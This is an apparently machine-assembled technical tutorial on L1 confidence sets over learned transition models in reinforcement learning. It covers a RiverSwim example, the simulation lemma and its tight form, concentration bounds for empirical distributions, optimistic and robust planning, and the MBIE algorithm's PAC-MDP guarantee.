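# L1 confidence sets over learned transition models: optimistic exploration and robustness to model error

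## Learned transition models and the two ways they can be wrong

An L1 confidence set is the set of probability distributions within a given L1 distance of an estimate. The data determine the distance, so that the set contains the true distribution with high probability. In reinforcement learning, the set represents an agent's uncertainty about the consequences of its actions. The agent estimates how its environment responds, then plans with the whole set around that estimate instead of trusting the estimate alone.

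An agent can plan for the most favourable model in the confidence set, which leads it to try actions it has seldom taken. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) and *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) prove that such agents learn efficiently. An agent can instead plan for the least favourable model, to guard against errors in what it has learned.

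### A river with five positions

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The transition model is the table of all these probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that remembering earlier states would not improve on the best policy that uses only the current state, so a policy can ignore them.

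RiverSwim is a small MDP that Strehl and Littman used, with six states, to test exploration. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026), a paper on planning by graph search, has a version with five positions, numbered 0 to 4. A river of this size can be solved by hand. The agent starts at position 0. Swimming left, with the current, always moves it one position left, or leaves it at 0. Swimming right is unreliable. From positions 1, 2 and 3, the agent moves back one position with probability 0.05, stays in place with probability 0.60 and moves forward one position with probability 0.35. From position 0, it moves forward with probability 0.6 and otherwise stays. At position 4, it stays with probability 0.6 and moves back one position with probability 0.4. Choosing left at position 0 gives a reward of 0.1, choosing right at position 4 gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0.

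The discounted value of a policy is the expected sum of its future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. If no reward exceeds 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. At that discount factor, staying at position 0 and always choosing left has a value of 1. Always swimming right is the best policy from every position, with a value of 1.77 from position 0 and 5.15 from position 4.

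The other common criterion is average reward, the amount a policy earns per step in the long run. Staying left earns 0.10 per step, and swimming right earns about 0.43. Jaksch and colleagues use average reward, while Strehl and Littman use discounted value.

The span is the largest value of any state minus the smallest. For the policy of swimming right, it is 5.15 − 1.77 = 3.38. An error in the transition probabilities does harm only by moving probability between states of different value, so the span limits how much harm it can do in a single step.

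### Estimating the river by counting

The agent doesn't know the figures 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35, so it counts. Let n(s, a) be the number of times it has taken action a in state s, and n(s, a, s′) the number of those times that it landed in s′. The estimate is the observed proportion:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

The nominal model is a table of the observed proportions of each outcome for every state and action. If the agent has swum right from position 2 twenty times, and it slipped back twice, stayed thirteen times and advanced five times, the estimated probabilities are 0.1, 0.65 and 0.25. The L1 distance between this estimate and the true distribution is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities of the three outcomes.

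| Outcome | True probability | Estimate | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back to 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Stay at 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Forward to 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The L1 distance is 0.20. It can range from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions with no outcome in common. Total variation distance is half the L1 distance, here 0.10, and equals the probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Papers use both distances, so comparing their bounds may require converting by a factor of two.

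This error has little effect in a single step. The expected value of the next position is 3.119 under the true distribution and 2.984 under the estimate, a difference of 0.135. The general upper bound on this difference, half the L1 distance times the span, is 0.34.

The error has a much larger effect over many steps. Suppose the agent has the same estimate at all three middle positions and its estimates at the two ends are exact. In its nominal model, swimming right from position 0 is worth 0.95, while staying is worth 1. An agent that plans with the nominal model therefore stays at position 0 forever and collects 1 instead of 1.77. Because it never swims right again, it also never gathers the data that would correct the error.

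### Error that data removes and error that it doesn't

The agent's estimate was wrong only because it rested on twenty attempts. This is sampling error. Twenty attempts at this stroke give an L1 error of about 0.2 on average, so the agent's error was not unusually large. The average error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts, so after two thousand attempts it would be about 0.02.

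That calculation treats the outcomes as independent draws, an assumption that needs justification because the agent's path determines how many draws it gets. Strehl and Littman give a chain of three states in which state 2 leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability, state 1 leads back to state 2, and state 3 is a dead end. An agent that has visited state 2 m times must have gone to state 1 on every visit except possibly the last. Its estimate of that transition probability is therefore 1 or (m − 1)/m, when the truth is 1/2. But such long runs are rare. Strehl and Littman prove that any particular sequence of outcomes is no more likely in the agent's experience than in independent draws, so the usual limits on the chance of a bad estimate still hold.

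Misspecification is error that more data of the same kind does not remove, because the model class or the source of the data does not match the environment. It has at least three common causes.

The state description may omit something relevant. Suppose the current is weak on half of all days and strong on the others, but the agent records only its position. On weak days, a stroke to the right moves the agent back, leaves it in place or moves it forward with probabilities 0, 0.50 and 0.50; on strong days, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20. If the agent makes equally many attempts on both kinds of day, the observed frequencies converge to 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. These are accurate averages, but their L1 distance from the true probabilities is 0.30 every day. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, mention this as a caveat to their results,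 which assume that the agent can observe the state.

The environment may change. If someone opens a dam upstream, the counts collected before then no longer reflect how the river flows. After a single change, new counts will eventually outweigh the old ones, provided the agent keeps trying the affected action. If the river keeps changing, the pooled estimate will keep lagging behind it.

The data may also come from a simulator that differs from reality. A million simulated strokes will give a very precise estimate of the simulator's current but won't reduce the gap between that current and the real one. Fitting the simulator to real records helps only up to a point. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses a method that fits a mixture of simulators, and finds that when none of the available simulators is right, the error settles at that of the best available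 approximation.

All three sources can occur together. In *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) study an operator, such as a retailer, that fits a simulator to historical sales and uses it to choose stock orders. Real demand depends on an unrecorded variable, which the simulator averages out and whose distribution drifts after the simulator is fitted. Refitting the simulator to new sales works if the drift has ended and shows up in those sales. It may not show up, because a store that sells out can't tell from its sales whether a larger order would also have sold. Parikh and colleagues prove that when the drift affects only an action that the current policy never takes, the loss relative to the best fixed policy grows with the square of the horizon, once the horizon is long enough. Whether more data would help can therefore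 depend on which actions the agent tries.

The distinction matters for confidence sets because a radius computed from counts shrinks as the counts grow, whichever kind of error is present. In the river with weak and strong days, enough attempts will produce a very small set that excludes the true transition probabilities for both kinds of day.

### From transition error to value error

How much can an error in the transition model distort the value of a policy? The standard answer is the simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh. In the form that Strehl and Littman give it, two MDPs share their states, actions and discount factor, and their rewards lie between 0 and Rmax. If their rewards differ by at most α and their transition distributions by at most β in L1 distance, at every state and action, then the values of any fixed policy in the two differ by at most

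(α + γ Rmax β) / (1 − γ)²

The proof is short. Call the largest difference in value Δ. The difference at any one state has three parts: the immediate rewards differ by at most α; the values of the next state differ by at most Δ, discounted to γΔ; and the two models spread probability differently over next states, which costs at most γβ times the largest possible value, Rmax/(1 − γ). Hence

Δ ≤ α + γΔ + γ Rmax β / (1 − γ)

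and solving for Δ gives the lemma, with the α term rounded up.

With γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1, exact rewards (α = 0) and a transition error of β = 0.1 (half the error in the river example), the bound is 0.09/0.01 = 9. No value can exceed 10, so the guarantee is nearly vacuous.

The square in the denominator reflects compounding. A wrong step puts the agent in the wrong place, every later step starts from there, and each of those steps adds an error of its own. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of future steps that matter, about ten when γ = 0.9, and the other from the error that has built up by the time the agent takes them. Jamieson, in lecture notes for a course on statistical reinforcement learning, gives the lemma as an exact identity:

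Q^π − Q̂^π = γ (I − γP̂^π)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V^π

Here Q^π and Q̂^π are the true and estimated values of taking each action and then following policy π. The factor (P − P̂)V^π is the one-step error, such as the 0.135 at position 2. The inverse matrix adds up these errors along the paths the agent would take in the learned model.

Part of the 9 comes from looseness in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, start from a version of the lemma with half the transition term. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change the difference in expected value between two distributions, so values can be measured from the midpoint of their range. This halves the largest deviation and lowers the bound to 4.5. The remaining looseness comes from how the older argument compounds errors. Its bound on the L1 distance between the two forecasts of the agent's position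 grows by β at every step without limit. With β = 0.1, that bound reaches 2, the largest possible distance between two distributions, after twenty steps and keeps growing.

Lobel and Parr track the overlap of the forecasts instead, meaning the probability they have in common. For two distributions at L1 distance β the overlap is 1 − β/2, and each step preserves at least that fraction of what was left. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − β/2)^t, which falls towards zero and cannot go below it. For rewards between 0 and 1 this gives

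|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − α) / (1 − γ(1 − β/2))

or about 3.1 in the example. No better bound is possible in terms of α, β and γ alone, because Lobel and Parr exhibit a case that attains it. In the real environment the agent sits in a state that pays 1 for ever. In the model it leaks away with probability β/2 per step into a state that pays nothing. The true value is 10 and the model's value is 6.9.

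With β = 0.1, α = 0 and Rmax = 1, the bounds compare as follows.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible value | 10 | 100 |
| Strehl and Littman's form | 9 | 990 |
| Form with centred values | 4.5 | 495 |
| Lobel and Parr's tight form | 3.1 | 83 |

The tight bound improves on the older ones most at long horizons, where the older bounds exceed the largest possible value several times over. Even so, at γ = 0.99 an L1 error of 0.1 can still distort a value by 83 out of a maximum of 100. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight bound to calculate how far ahead an agent can plan before the learned model and the true one may rank two policies in opposite orders, by more than a chosen margin in each. For an L1 error of 0.1 and a margin of 1, this limit is an effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) of about 5.5 steps.

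These are worst cases, and the error in the river is much smaller. With an L1 error of 0.2 at the middle positions, the tight bound is 4.7, but the value of swimming right is off by at most 1.1. This is because the L1 distance ignores where the misplaced probability goes, and in the river it goes to a neighbouring position of similar value. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites the tightness result as a reason to change how the model is trained, since sharper analysis of the same quantity would add little.

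### Which model to plan for

An agent with limited data has a set of models that fit what it has seen, and it must choose a policy. It can plan for the model at the centre of the set, which Jamieson's notes call "Estimate P, Then Plan". In those notes, the learner can query a simulator equally often for every state and action, so no action lacks data. An agent that has to gather data by acting in the environment may have too little data on some actions. Lobel and Parr show that if it plans for the centre, its loss relative to the best policy can be up to twice the value error, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the agent picks.

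The agent can also plan for the best or the worst model in the set. Suppose the set contains, at each middle position, every distribution over the three outcomes within an L1 distance of 0.20 of the estimate. Under the most favourable model, the probabilities of moving back, staying and moving forward are 0, 0.65 and 0.35, and swimming right from position 0 is worth 1.98. Under the least favourable, they are 0.20, 0.65 and 0.15, and swimming is worth 0.23. Staying at position 0 is worth 1 under both models, so the agent that plans for the best model swims, and the agents that plan for the centre or the worst stay. Planning for the best model is the right choice in the true river, where swimming is worth 1.77. If the least favourable model had been the true one, an agent that kept swimming would have received 0.23 instead of 1.

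## Why the L1 norm, and how to plan inside an L1 set

In the river example, the agent planned inside a set of L1 radius 0.20. It could have used another distance, such as the largest error in any single probability. L1 distance suits planning because it determines the most that a model error can change an expected value. The bound on it also tightens at a known rate as data accumulate, and a planner can find the best and worst models in the set by doing little more than sorting the states.

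### What an L1 error can do to a value

A planner uses a transition distribution to average the values of the next states. If the true distribution is p, the estimate is p̂ and the values are V, the error in that average is Σ(p̂ − p)V. Jaksch and colleagues measure the values from the midpoint of their range, as in the centred form of the simulation lemma. No entry of the centred function w is larger in size than half the span, which gives the bound already used for the river:

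|Σ(p̂ − p)V| = |Σ(p̂ − p)w| ≤ ‖p̂ − p‖₁ · span(V) / 2

where ‖p̂ − p‖₁ is the L1 distance.

Some value function always reaches this bound. One such function gives value 1 to every state whose probability the estimate overstates, and 0 to the rest. Its error is the total overstatement, which is half the L1 distance because overstatements and understatements must balance. The river estimate overstated the chances of moving back and of staying, so if positions 1 and 2 were worth 1 and position 3 were worth 0, the expected value would be off by 0.10, half the L1 distance of 0.20. The largest error in expected next-state value, over all value functions of span 1, is therefore exactly half the L1 distance. This is a duality, meaning that a distance between two distributions equals the largest difference between their expected values over a class of functions.

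The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference in the probability of any event (a set of outcomes). Berend and Kontorovich (2012) cite this as Scheffé's identity in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution*, and for that reason they consider L1 in some sense the most natural distance between distributions.

By duality, an L1 set of radius r contains exactly those distributions whose expected values differ from the estimate's by at most r/2 for every value function of span 1. Covering all these functions is useful because the relevant one isn't known beforehand. Planning produces it, and it depends on the same counts as the estimate. A guarantee for one value function fixed before the data are collected could be tighter, and methods that avoid the dependence on the number of states start from such a guarantee.

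### From counts to a radius

Weissman, Ordentlich and colleagues supplied the standard bound in a 2003 technical report, *Inequalities for the L1 Deviation of the Empirical Distribution*. Suppose an action has S possible next states, and p̂ holds the frequencies observed in n independent draws from p. Then for any ε > 0

P(‖p − p̂‖₁ ≥ ε) ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−nε²/2)

The factor 2^S comes from counting sets of states. Let A be the set of states whose observed frequencies exceed their true probabilities. If the L1 error is at least ε, then by Scheffé's identity the observed frequency of A exceeds its true probability by at least ε/2. For any one set fixed in advance, the observed frequency is an average of n independent yes-or-no outcomes, so by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of an excess that large is at most exp(−2n(ε/2)²) = exp(−nε²/2). The empty set and the full set never have any error,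 so adding up the chances for the other 2^S − 2 sets gives the inequality. With three states, there are six such sets, consisting of each state alone and each pair.

To get a radius, set the right-hand side equal to the acceptable chance of failure δ and solve for ε:

r = √( 2 [ln(2^S − 2) + ln(1/δ)] / n )

Strehl and Littman use this radius, with n(s, a) for n. When S is large, ln(2^S − 2) is about 0.69 S, so the radius is roughly proportional to √(S/n). A radius of 0.2 at 95% confidence requires n = 50 × [ln(2^S − 2) + 3.00], which is about 240 observations when S = 3 and about 3,600 when S = 100.

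Twenty strokes in the river already gave an average error of about 0.2, but a 95% guarantee also has to cover unlucky samples. A normal approximation using the river's true probabilities puts the number of strokes needed at a little over 100. The inequality therefore requires rather more than twice as many strokes as necessary, which seems reasonable for a bound that holds whatever the true distribution is.

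The growth with S is mostly not slack. If an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, even the average L1 error falls to 0.2 only after about 1,600 observations. Berend and Kontorovich prove a lower bound on the average error which, for evenly spread distributions like this one, grows as √(S/n). They also reach an upper bound without counting subsets. The average error is at most √(S/n), and changing one observation can move the L1 error by at most 2/n, so the error seldom rises far above its average. The resulting radius is

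√(S/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

At 95% confidence, this radius requires slightly more observations than Weissman's for 100 states (about 3,900 against 3,600) and fewer for 1,000 states (about 29,000 against 34,800). The two require the same number at around 160 states.

Some distributions are easier to learn than others. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) restates the fuller form of Weissman's theorem, in which the exponent is −nφε²/4. The number φ is at least 2, and it equals 2 only when some set of outcomes has a probability of exactly one half. If an action has one outcome with probability 0.99, φ is about 4.7 and the agent needs less than half as many observations as at φ = 2. For the river's stroke, φ is 2.03, so the reduction is tiny. Because φ depends on the true distribution, which the agent doesn't know,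 confidence sets normally use φ = 2. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer instead give bounds that the agent can compute entirely from the sample.

The 95% so far applies to one state and action at one moment, but a planner needs every set in its table to contain the true transition distribution at the same time. The usual remedy is to split δ among all the sets. This requires few extra observations because the number required depends on δ only through a logarithm. With 100 states and two actions there are 200 sets, and dividing δ by 200 raises the number of observations each set requires from about 3,600 to about 3,900.

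An agent that recomputes its sets as it learns must also allow for failure at every recomputation. Strehl and Littman cap the number of observations per state and action at m and divide δ by m as well. Jaksch and colleagues set no limit on how long the agent runs. At step t, they allow each set, for each possible count, a failure probability of δ/(20t⁷SA), where A is the number of actions. They then replace the resulting radius with a simpler and larger one, √(14 S ln(2At/δ)/n), which is convenient in their proofs but takes many more observations to shrink. With 100 states, two actions, δ = 0.05 and a million steps, the simpler formula gives a radius of 0.2 after about 637,000 observations, while the original gives it after about 8,900, so the original is the better choice for an implementation.

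### Intervals on single probabilities

An alternative is to give each transition probability its own lower and upper limit. Givan, Leach and Dean (2000) studied such models, which they called bounded-parameter MDPs. If all the intervals have the same half-width, the set is an L∞ set, which limits the largest single error and not the sum of the absolute errors.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the intervals directly. For all S probabilities to lie inside with confidence 1 − δ, a half-width of √(ln(2S/δ)/(2n)) is enough. Each single error is then well under control, but S of them can add up. Berend and Kontorovich write down the L1 bound that follows:

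P(‖p − p̂‖₁ > ε) ≤ 2S exp(−2nε²/S²)

Solving for ε gives a radius of S√(ln(2S/δ)/(2n)). This grows in proportion to S, while Weissman's radius grows as √S. Using separate intervals therefore makes the L1 error bound larger by a factor of about √S, and reaching the same bound takes about S times as many observations. Logarithmic factors increase both gaps further.

| Observations for an L1 error below 0.2 at 95% confidence | S = 3 | S = 100 |
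|---|---|---|
| Weissman's inequality | 240 | 3,600 |
| Separate Hoeffding intervals | 540 | 1,040,000 |

The L∞ set contains distributions very far from the estimate, so crude summation explains only part of this gap. Suppose an agent has seen each of 100 next states equally often in 3,600 observations. Each estimated probability is 0.01, and each interval runs from 0 to about 0.044. The set then includes distributions that put all their probability on 23 states. Their L1 distance from the estimate is about 1.54, out of a maximum of 2, whereas the L1 set built from the same data has a radius of 0.20.

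Strehl and Littman note the difference when comparing their planning problem with that of Givan and colleagues: "The attainment of our sample-complexity bounds require the use of L1 norms." Sample complexity here is the number of steps on which the agent acts noticeably worse than the best policy. Their bound on it grows as S², where S is the number of states. One factor of S arises because the agent has S states to learn about, and the other because each action must be observed a number of times proportional to S. With the cruder L1 bound from separate intervals, each action would have to be observed a number of times proportional to S², and the bound on sample complexity would grow as S³.

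Optimistic planning also works with separate intervals, but this proof gives a weaker guarantee for them. The comparison also assumes Hoeffding intervals, which have the same width for common and rare outcomes. The observed frequency of a rare outcome varies much less than that of a common one, and intervals that account for this are far narrower for rare outcomes.

### Finding the best and worst models

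Suppose the planner has a value for every next state and must find the distribution in the set with the highest expected value. This is a linear programme, so general-purpose software could solve it, but Strehl and Littman give a direct method.

Suppose three next states have values 10, 5 and 0, and estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The nominal expected value is 6.5. Since the L1 distance is twice the probability moved, a radius of 0.2 allows the planner to move 0.1. It adds 0.1 to the most valuable state and removes the same amount from the least valuable, continuing with the next least valuable if that state runs out. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which raises the expected value to 7.5.

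The planner finds the least favourable model by the same procedure with the order reversed. It moves a probability of 0.1 from the most valuable state to the least valuable one, which gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and an expected value of 5.5.

With a radius of 0.6, the planner can move 0.3 of the probability. In the favourable direction, it takes all 0.2 from the worst state and the remaining 0.1 from the middle state, where moving probability gains less. In the unfavourable direction, it can take the full 0.3 from the best state, which has a probability of 0.5.

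| Radius | Model | Probabilities of values 10, 5, 0 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nominal | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | Best | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | Worst | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | Best | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 9.0 |
| 0.6 | Worst | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 3.5 |

At the smaller radius, the best and worst values are equally far from the nominal value. At the larger radius, the best is 2.5 above it and the worst is 3.0 below. The duality bound, half the radius times the span, allows a change of 3.0 in either direction, but probabilities cannot be negative, and here that constraint reduces only the favourable change. If the estimate put most of its probability on bad states, the constraint would reduce the unfavourable change instead.

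Suppose the radius is still 0.2 and the agent must choose between this uncertain action and a second action whose value it knows. If the known action is worth 7, only the optimist chooses the uncertain one, which it values at 7.5. If the known action is worth 6, the optimist and the nominal planner choose the uncertain action, while the robust planner values it at 5.5 and chooses the known one.

The radius determines how long such disagreements last. With three outcomes and 95% confidence, a radius of 0.6 corresponds to about 27 observations and a radius of 0.2 to about 240. If further trials leave the estimated proportions unchanged, the radius drops below 0.1 after about 960 observations. The optimist's figure then falls below 7, and the optimist switches to the known action. The robust planner's figure rises above 6 at the same count, but the observations must come from another source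 because the robust planner doesn't make them itself.

An exchange argument proves that the procedure is optimal. At distance r from the estimate, the increases in probability add up to r/2, and so do the decreases. Moving any of the increase to the most valuable state can't lower the expected value. Neither can shifting any of the decrease to a less valuable state that still has probability left. Making all such exchanges produces the distribution that the procedure finds.

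The L1 set does not restrict which states an action can reach, so the procedure may move probability to a state that the action has never led to. Taleghan, Dietterich and colleagues (2015) note in *PAC Optimal MDP Planning with Application to Invasive Species Management* that this usually happens in optimistic planning, because unvisited states keep the highest possible value. Ruling out unreachable states makes a difference even when the values are accurate. From position 2 in the river, with a radius of 0.20 and the values of swimming right, the best model raises the expected next value by 0.17 if the agent knows that a stroke ends at most one position away. If the agent doesn't know this, the increase is 0.31, because the best model moves it to position 4 with probability 0.1. It is therefore worth building known restrictions into the set, which also reduces S and therefore the radius.

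### What the planning costs

Strehl and Littman sort the next states separately for each state-action pair, which takes time proportional to S log S per pair. Jaksch and colleagues observe that one sort is enough for the whole table, since every pair uses the same next-state values. Each pair then needs only on the order of S steps, so one pass over the table takes on the order of S²A steps. By this count, planning with the whole set takes about as long as planning with a single known model, which generally also needs on the order of S steps per pair to compute an expected value over S next states.

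Specialised methods are much faster than general-purpose software. In *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020) put the worst-case time of generic linear programming at roughly the fourth power of the number of states, and the planner has to solve this problem for every state at every pass. They study the robust case, for which specialised L1 methods already existed. Their contribution includes a method for weighted L1 distances, which count errors on some states more heavily than on others. Simple sorting is not enough for these distances, but their method is nearly as fast.

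Ho and colleagues also list comparably fast methods for L∞ sets, for L2 sets (which limit the sum of squared errors) and for sets based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far one distribution is from another. Jaksch and colleagues note that their procedure adapts easily to separate limits on each probability. Speed makes L1 sets practical, but the reasons to prefer them to L∞ sets are duality and concentration.

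### Why repeated updates settle

The values 10, 5 and 0 were given in advance. In a full planning problem, the value of each next state depends on what the agent does afterwards and on which model applies there. The planner therefore begins with arbitrary values and updates them repeatedly. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s′) for the largest Q(s′, a′) over the actions in s′. With known rewards R, the optimistic update is

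Q′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ max Σ p(s′) V(s′)

where the maximum runs over all p in the L1 set for s and a. The robust update has a minimum in place of that maximum. Both updates treat each set on its own, which is legitimate because these sets are rectangular: the model for one state and action places no restriction on the model for another.

Repeated updating converges because each update is a contraction, meaning that the largest gap between any two tables of values shrinks to at most γ times its previous size. Strehl and Littman prove this for the optimistic update. Consider the state and action where the updated values of two tables, Q and W, differ most, and suppose the updated Q is larger there. Let p₁ be the distribution that the maximum selects for Q. The maximum for W is at least the expected value of W's next-state values under p₁, so replacing that maximum with this expected value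 can only widen the gap. Both sides then use the same distribution and the rewards cancel, leaving γ times the average, under p₁, of the differences between the two tables' next-state values. An average can't exceed the largest difference, so the new gap is at most γ times the old one.

For the robust update, the proof uses the distribution that attains the minimum for W. Replacing Q's minimizing distribution with this one can only raise Q's side and widen the gap, and the remaining steps are the same.

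A contraction update leaves exactly one table of values unchanged, and repeating the update approaches that table from any starting point. The number of passes depends on γ, not on the size of the set. Reducing the initial error a thousandfold takes at most 66 passes when γ = 0.9 and 688 when γ = 0.99.

The average-reward criterion has no discount factor, so this argument fails. Ordinary updating can then keep oscillating if the chosen policy moves through the states in a fixed cycle. Jaksch and colleagues show that optimism over an L1 set prevents this. For every state and action, each pass shifts probability towards the same most valuable state, including for the action chosen in that state. The agent therefore always has some chance of staying there for another step, which breaks any fixed cycle. This reasoning requires every radius to be above zero, and convergence also requires the set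 to contain at least one model in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

The optimistic and robust calculations use the same set and the same procedure, so an agent can run both. Taleghan and colleagues do this for a river management problem in which a manager must decide each year where to remove tamarisk, an invasive plant, and where to plant native species. Their planner learns from a slow simulator and needs a rule for when to stop querying it. It computes the best and worst values of the starting state over its sets. If the sets all contain the true distributions, the value of the optimal policy lies between these two. The planner stops when the gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance and returns the policy with the highest worst-case value.

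## The case for optimism: MBIE and UCRL2

An agent that plans for the most favourable model in its set will often be wrong about its environment. Those who favour optimism accept this because they expect the agent's experience to correct the errors. If the favourable model is roughly accurate, the agent earns close to the largest possible reward. If it isn't, the agent keeps taking an action whose results differ from the model's predictions, and those results shrink the set until the agent changes its policy. Strehl and Littman (2005), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*, call this the "Pangloss assumption", after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes he lives in the best of all possible worlds. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) makes the same argument in terms of regret. It argues that optimism causes no regret when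 it is well placed, and otherwise soon produces data that lead the agent to avoid the action.

When an agent overestimates the value of an action, it tries the action and collects data that can correct the error. Underestimates don't correct themselves, because the agent avoids the action and learns nothing more about it. This is why the agent that underestimated swimming in the river never swam again.

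The correction can make an agent keep choosing a poor action. Suppose the least favourable model in the earlier river example is the true one, so that swimming from position 0 is worth 0.23 and staying is worth 1. An optimistic agent with large confidence sets still swims. If its estimates match the true probabilities and it has tried the three middle positions equally often, it stops swimming when the radius falls to about 0.21. With three outcomes per stroke and 95% confidence, that takes about 220 strokes at each position.

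### From slot machines to known states

The idea comes from the k-armed bandit, a problem with k slot-machine arms whose average payoffs the player doesn't know. Kaelbling's interval estimation (1993) computes a confidence interval for each arm's average payoff and pulls the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. If that interval is narrow, the arm must be close to the best one, and if it is wide, pulling the arm narrows it.

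In an MDP, an action also affects which state comes next, so the agent may have to plan many steps ahead to reach something it knows little about. Kearns and Singh's algorithm E3 divides the table into known and unknown entries, and the entry for a state and action becomes known after m trials. E3 computes one policy for exploring and another for collecting reward, and it explores whenever the exploring policy has a large enough chance of reaching an unknown entry. R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, needs only one policy. Its model gives every unknown entry the largest possible value, so ordinary planning sends the agent toward those entries. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) analyses both algorithms in a single framework.

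Both algorithms ignore an action's results until its m trials are complete, so a clearly bad action gets as many trials as a promising one. Interval estimation would drop the bad action early. Wiering and Schmidhuber had already extended interval estimation to MDPs in 1998, but their intervals relied on a normal approximation and they proved no guarantee.

### MBIE

Model-based interval estimation (MBIE) is Strehl and Littman's version with sound intervals. For each state and action, the agent also keeps the average R̂ of the n rewards it has observed, and it builds two sets. The set for the average reward contains every value within √(ln(2/δ_R)/(2n)) of R̂, by Hoeffding's inequality, where δ_R is the acceptable chance of failure. The set for the transition distribution is the L1 set with Weissman's radius. MBIE solves for the values that are best over both sets at once:

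Q̃(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + √(ln(2/δ_R)/(2n)) + γ max Σ p(s′) Ṽ(s′)

The right-hand side is the optimistic update already described, with an allowance for uncertain rewards, where Ṽ(s′) is the largest Q̃ available in s′. An action the agent has never tried gets the value 1/(1 − γ), the most any policy could earn. At each step the agent takes the action with the largest Q̃, records the result and solves the equations again.

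The 2008 version of MBIE ignores new data for a state-action pair after m observations. This cap is there to help the proof, since Strehl and Littman note that the value of a constantly changing policy is hard to track. In their experiments, a very large or infinite m worked better.

This kind of guarantee is called PAC-MDP, for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes". A step counts as a mistake if the value of the agent's current policy, from the state the agent is in, is more than ε below that of the optimal policy. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, both the number of mistakes and the computation per step stay below some polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The definition can't limit when the mistakes occur, because an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of its environment and will make mistakes there when it arrives.

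For MBIE, Strehl and Littman's Theorem 1 limits the number of bad steps to the order of

SA / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) × [S + ln(SA/(ε(1 − γ)δ))] × ln(1/δ) × ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))

or S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) without the logarithms. They also prove that an algorithm with few bad steps has a low average loss, meaning that the discounted rewards it actually collects fall little short of the optimal value on average.

### Why the bad steps run out

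The proof first splits δ among all the confidence sets, so that with high probability every set contains the true distribution. Strehl and Littman show by induction on the planner's passes that Q̃ is then never below the true optimal value. The starting values of 1/(1 − γ) are at least the optimal values. Each later pass maximizes over a set that includes the true distribution, so the result is at least the value that distribution would give.

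The rest of the proof separates known entries from unknown ones, although MBIE itself does not. Once an entry has m observations, the model MBIE plans with is within a small L1 distance of the truth for that entry. Strehl and Littman then define a hybrid environment that matches the real one on known entries and MBIE's model on the others. By the simulation lemma, if m is large enough, the value of MBIE's policy in the hybrid is within ε₁ of its value in the model.

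The hybrid and the real environment differ only if the agent reaches an unknown entry. Let H be a number of steps large enough that later rewards hardly matter. The agent's real value over H steps is then at least its value in the hybrid minus

(probability of reaching an unknown entry within H steps) / (1 − γ)

If that probability is below ε₁(1 − γ), the loss is below ε₁. The simulation lemma adds an error of at most ε₁, and cutting off the future at H adds at most another ε₁, so the agent's real value is within 3ε₁ of the value in its own model. The model's value is at least the optimal value, so setting ε₁ = ε/3 puts the policy within ε of optimal.

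If the probability is larger, the step may be bad, but the agent has a real chance of adding an observation to an unknown entry. Only SAm such observations are possible before every entry is known. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of such steps is at most of the order of mSAH/(ε₁(1 − γ)) × ln(1/δ), which gives the theorem. This makes the self-correction argument exact by limiting how often the agent can be wrong.

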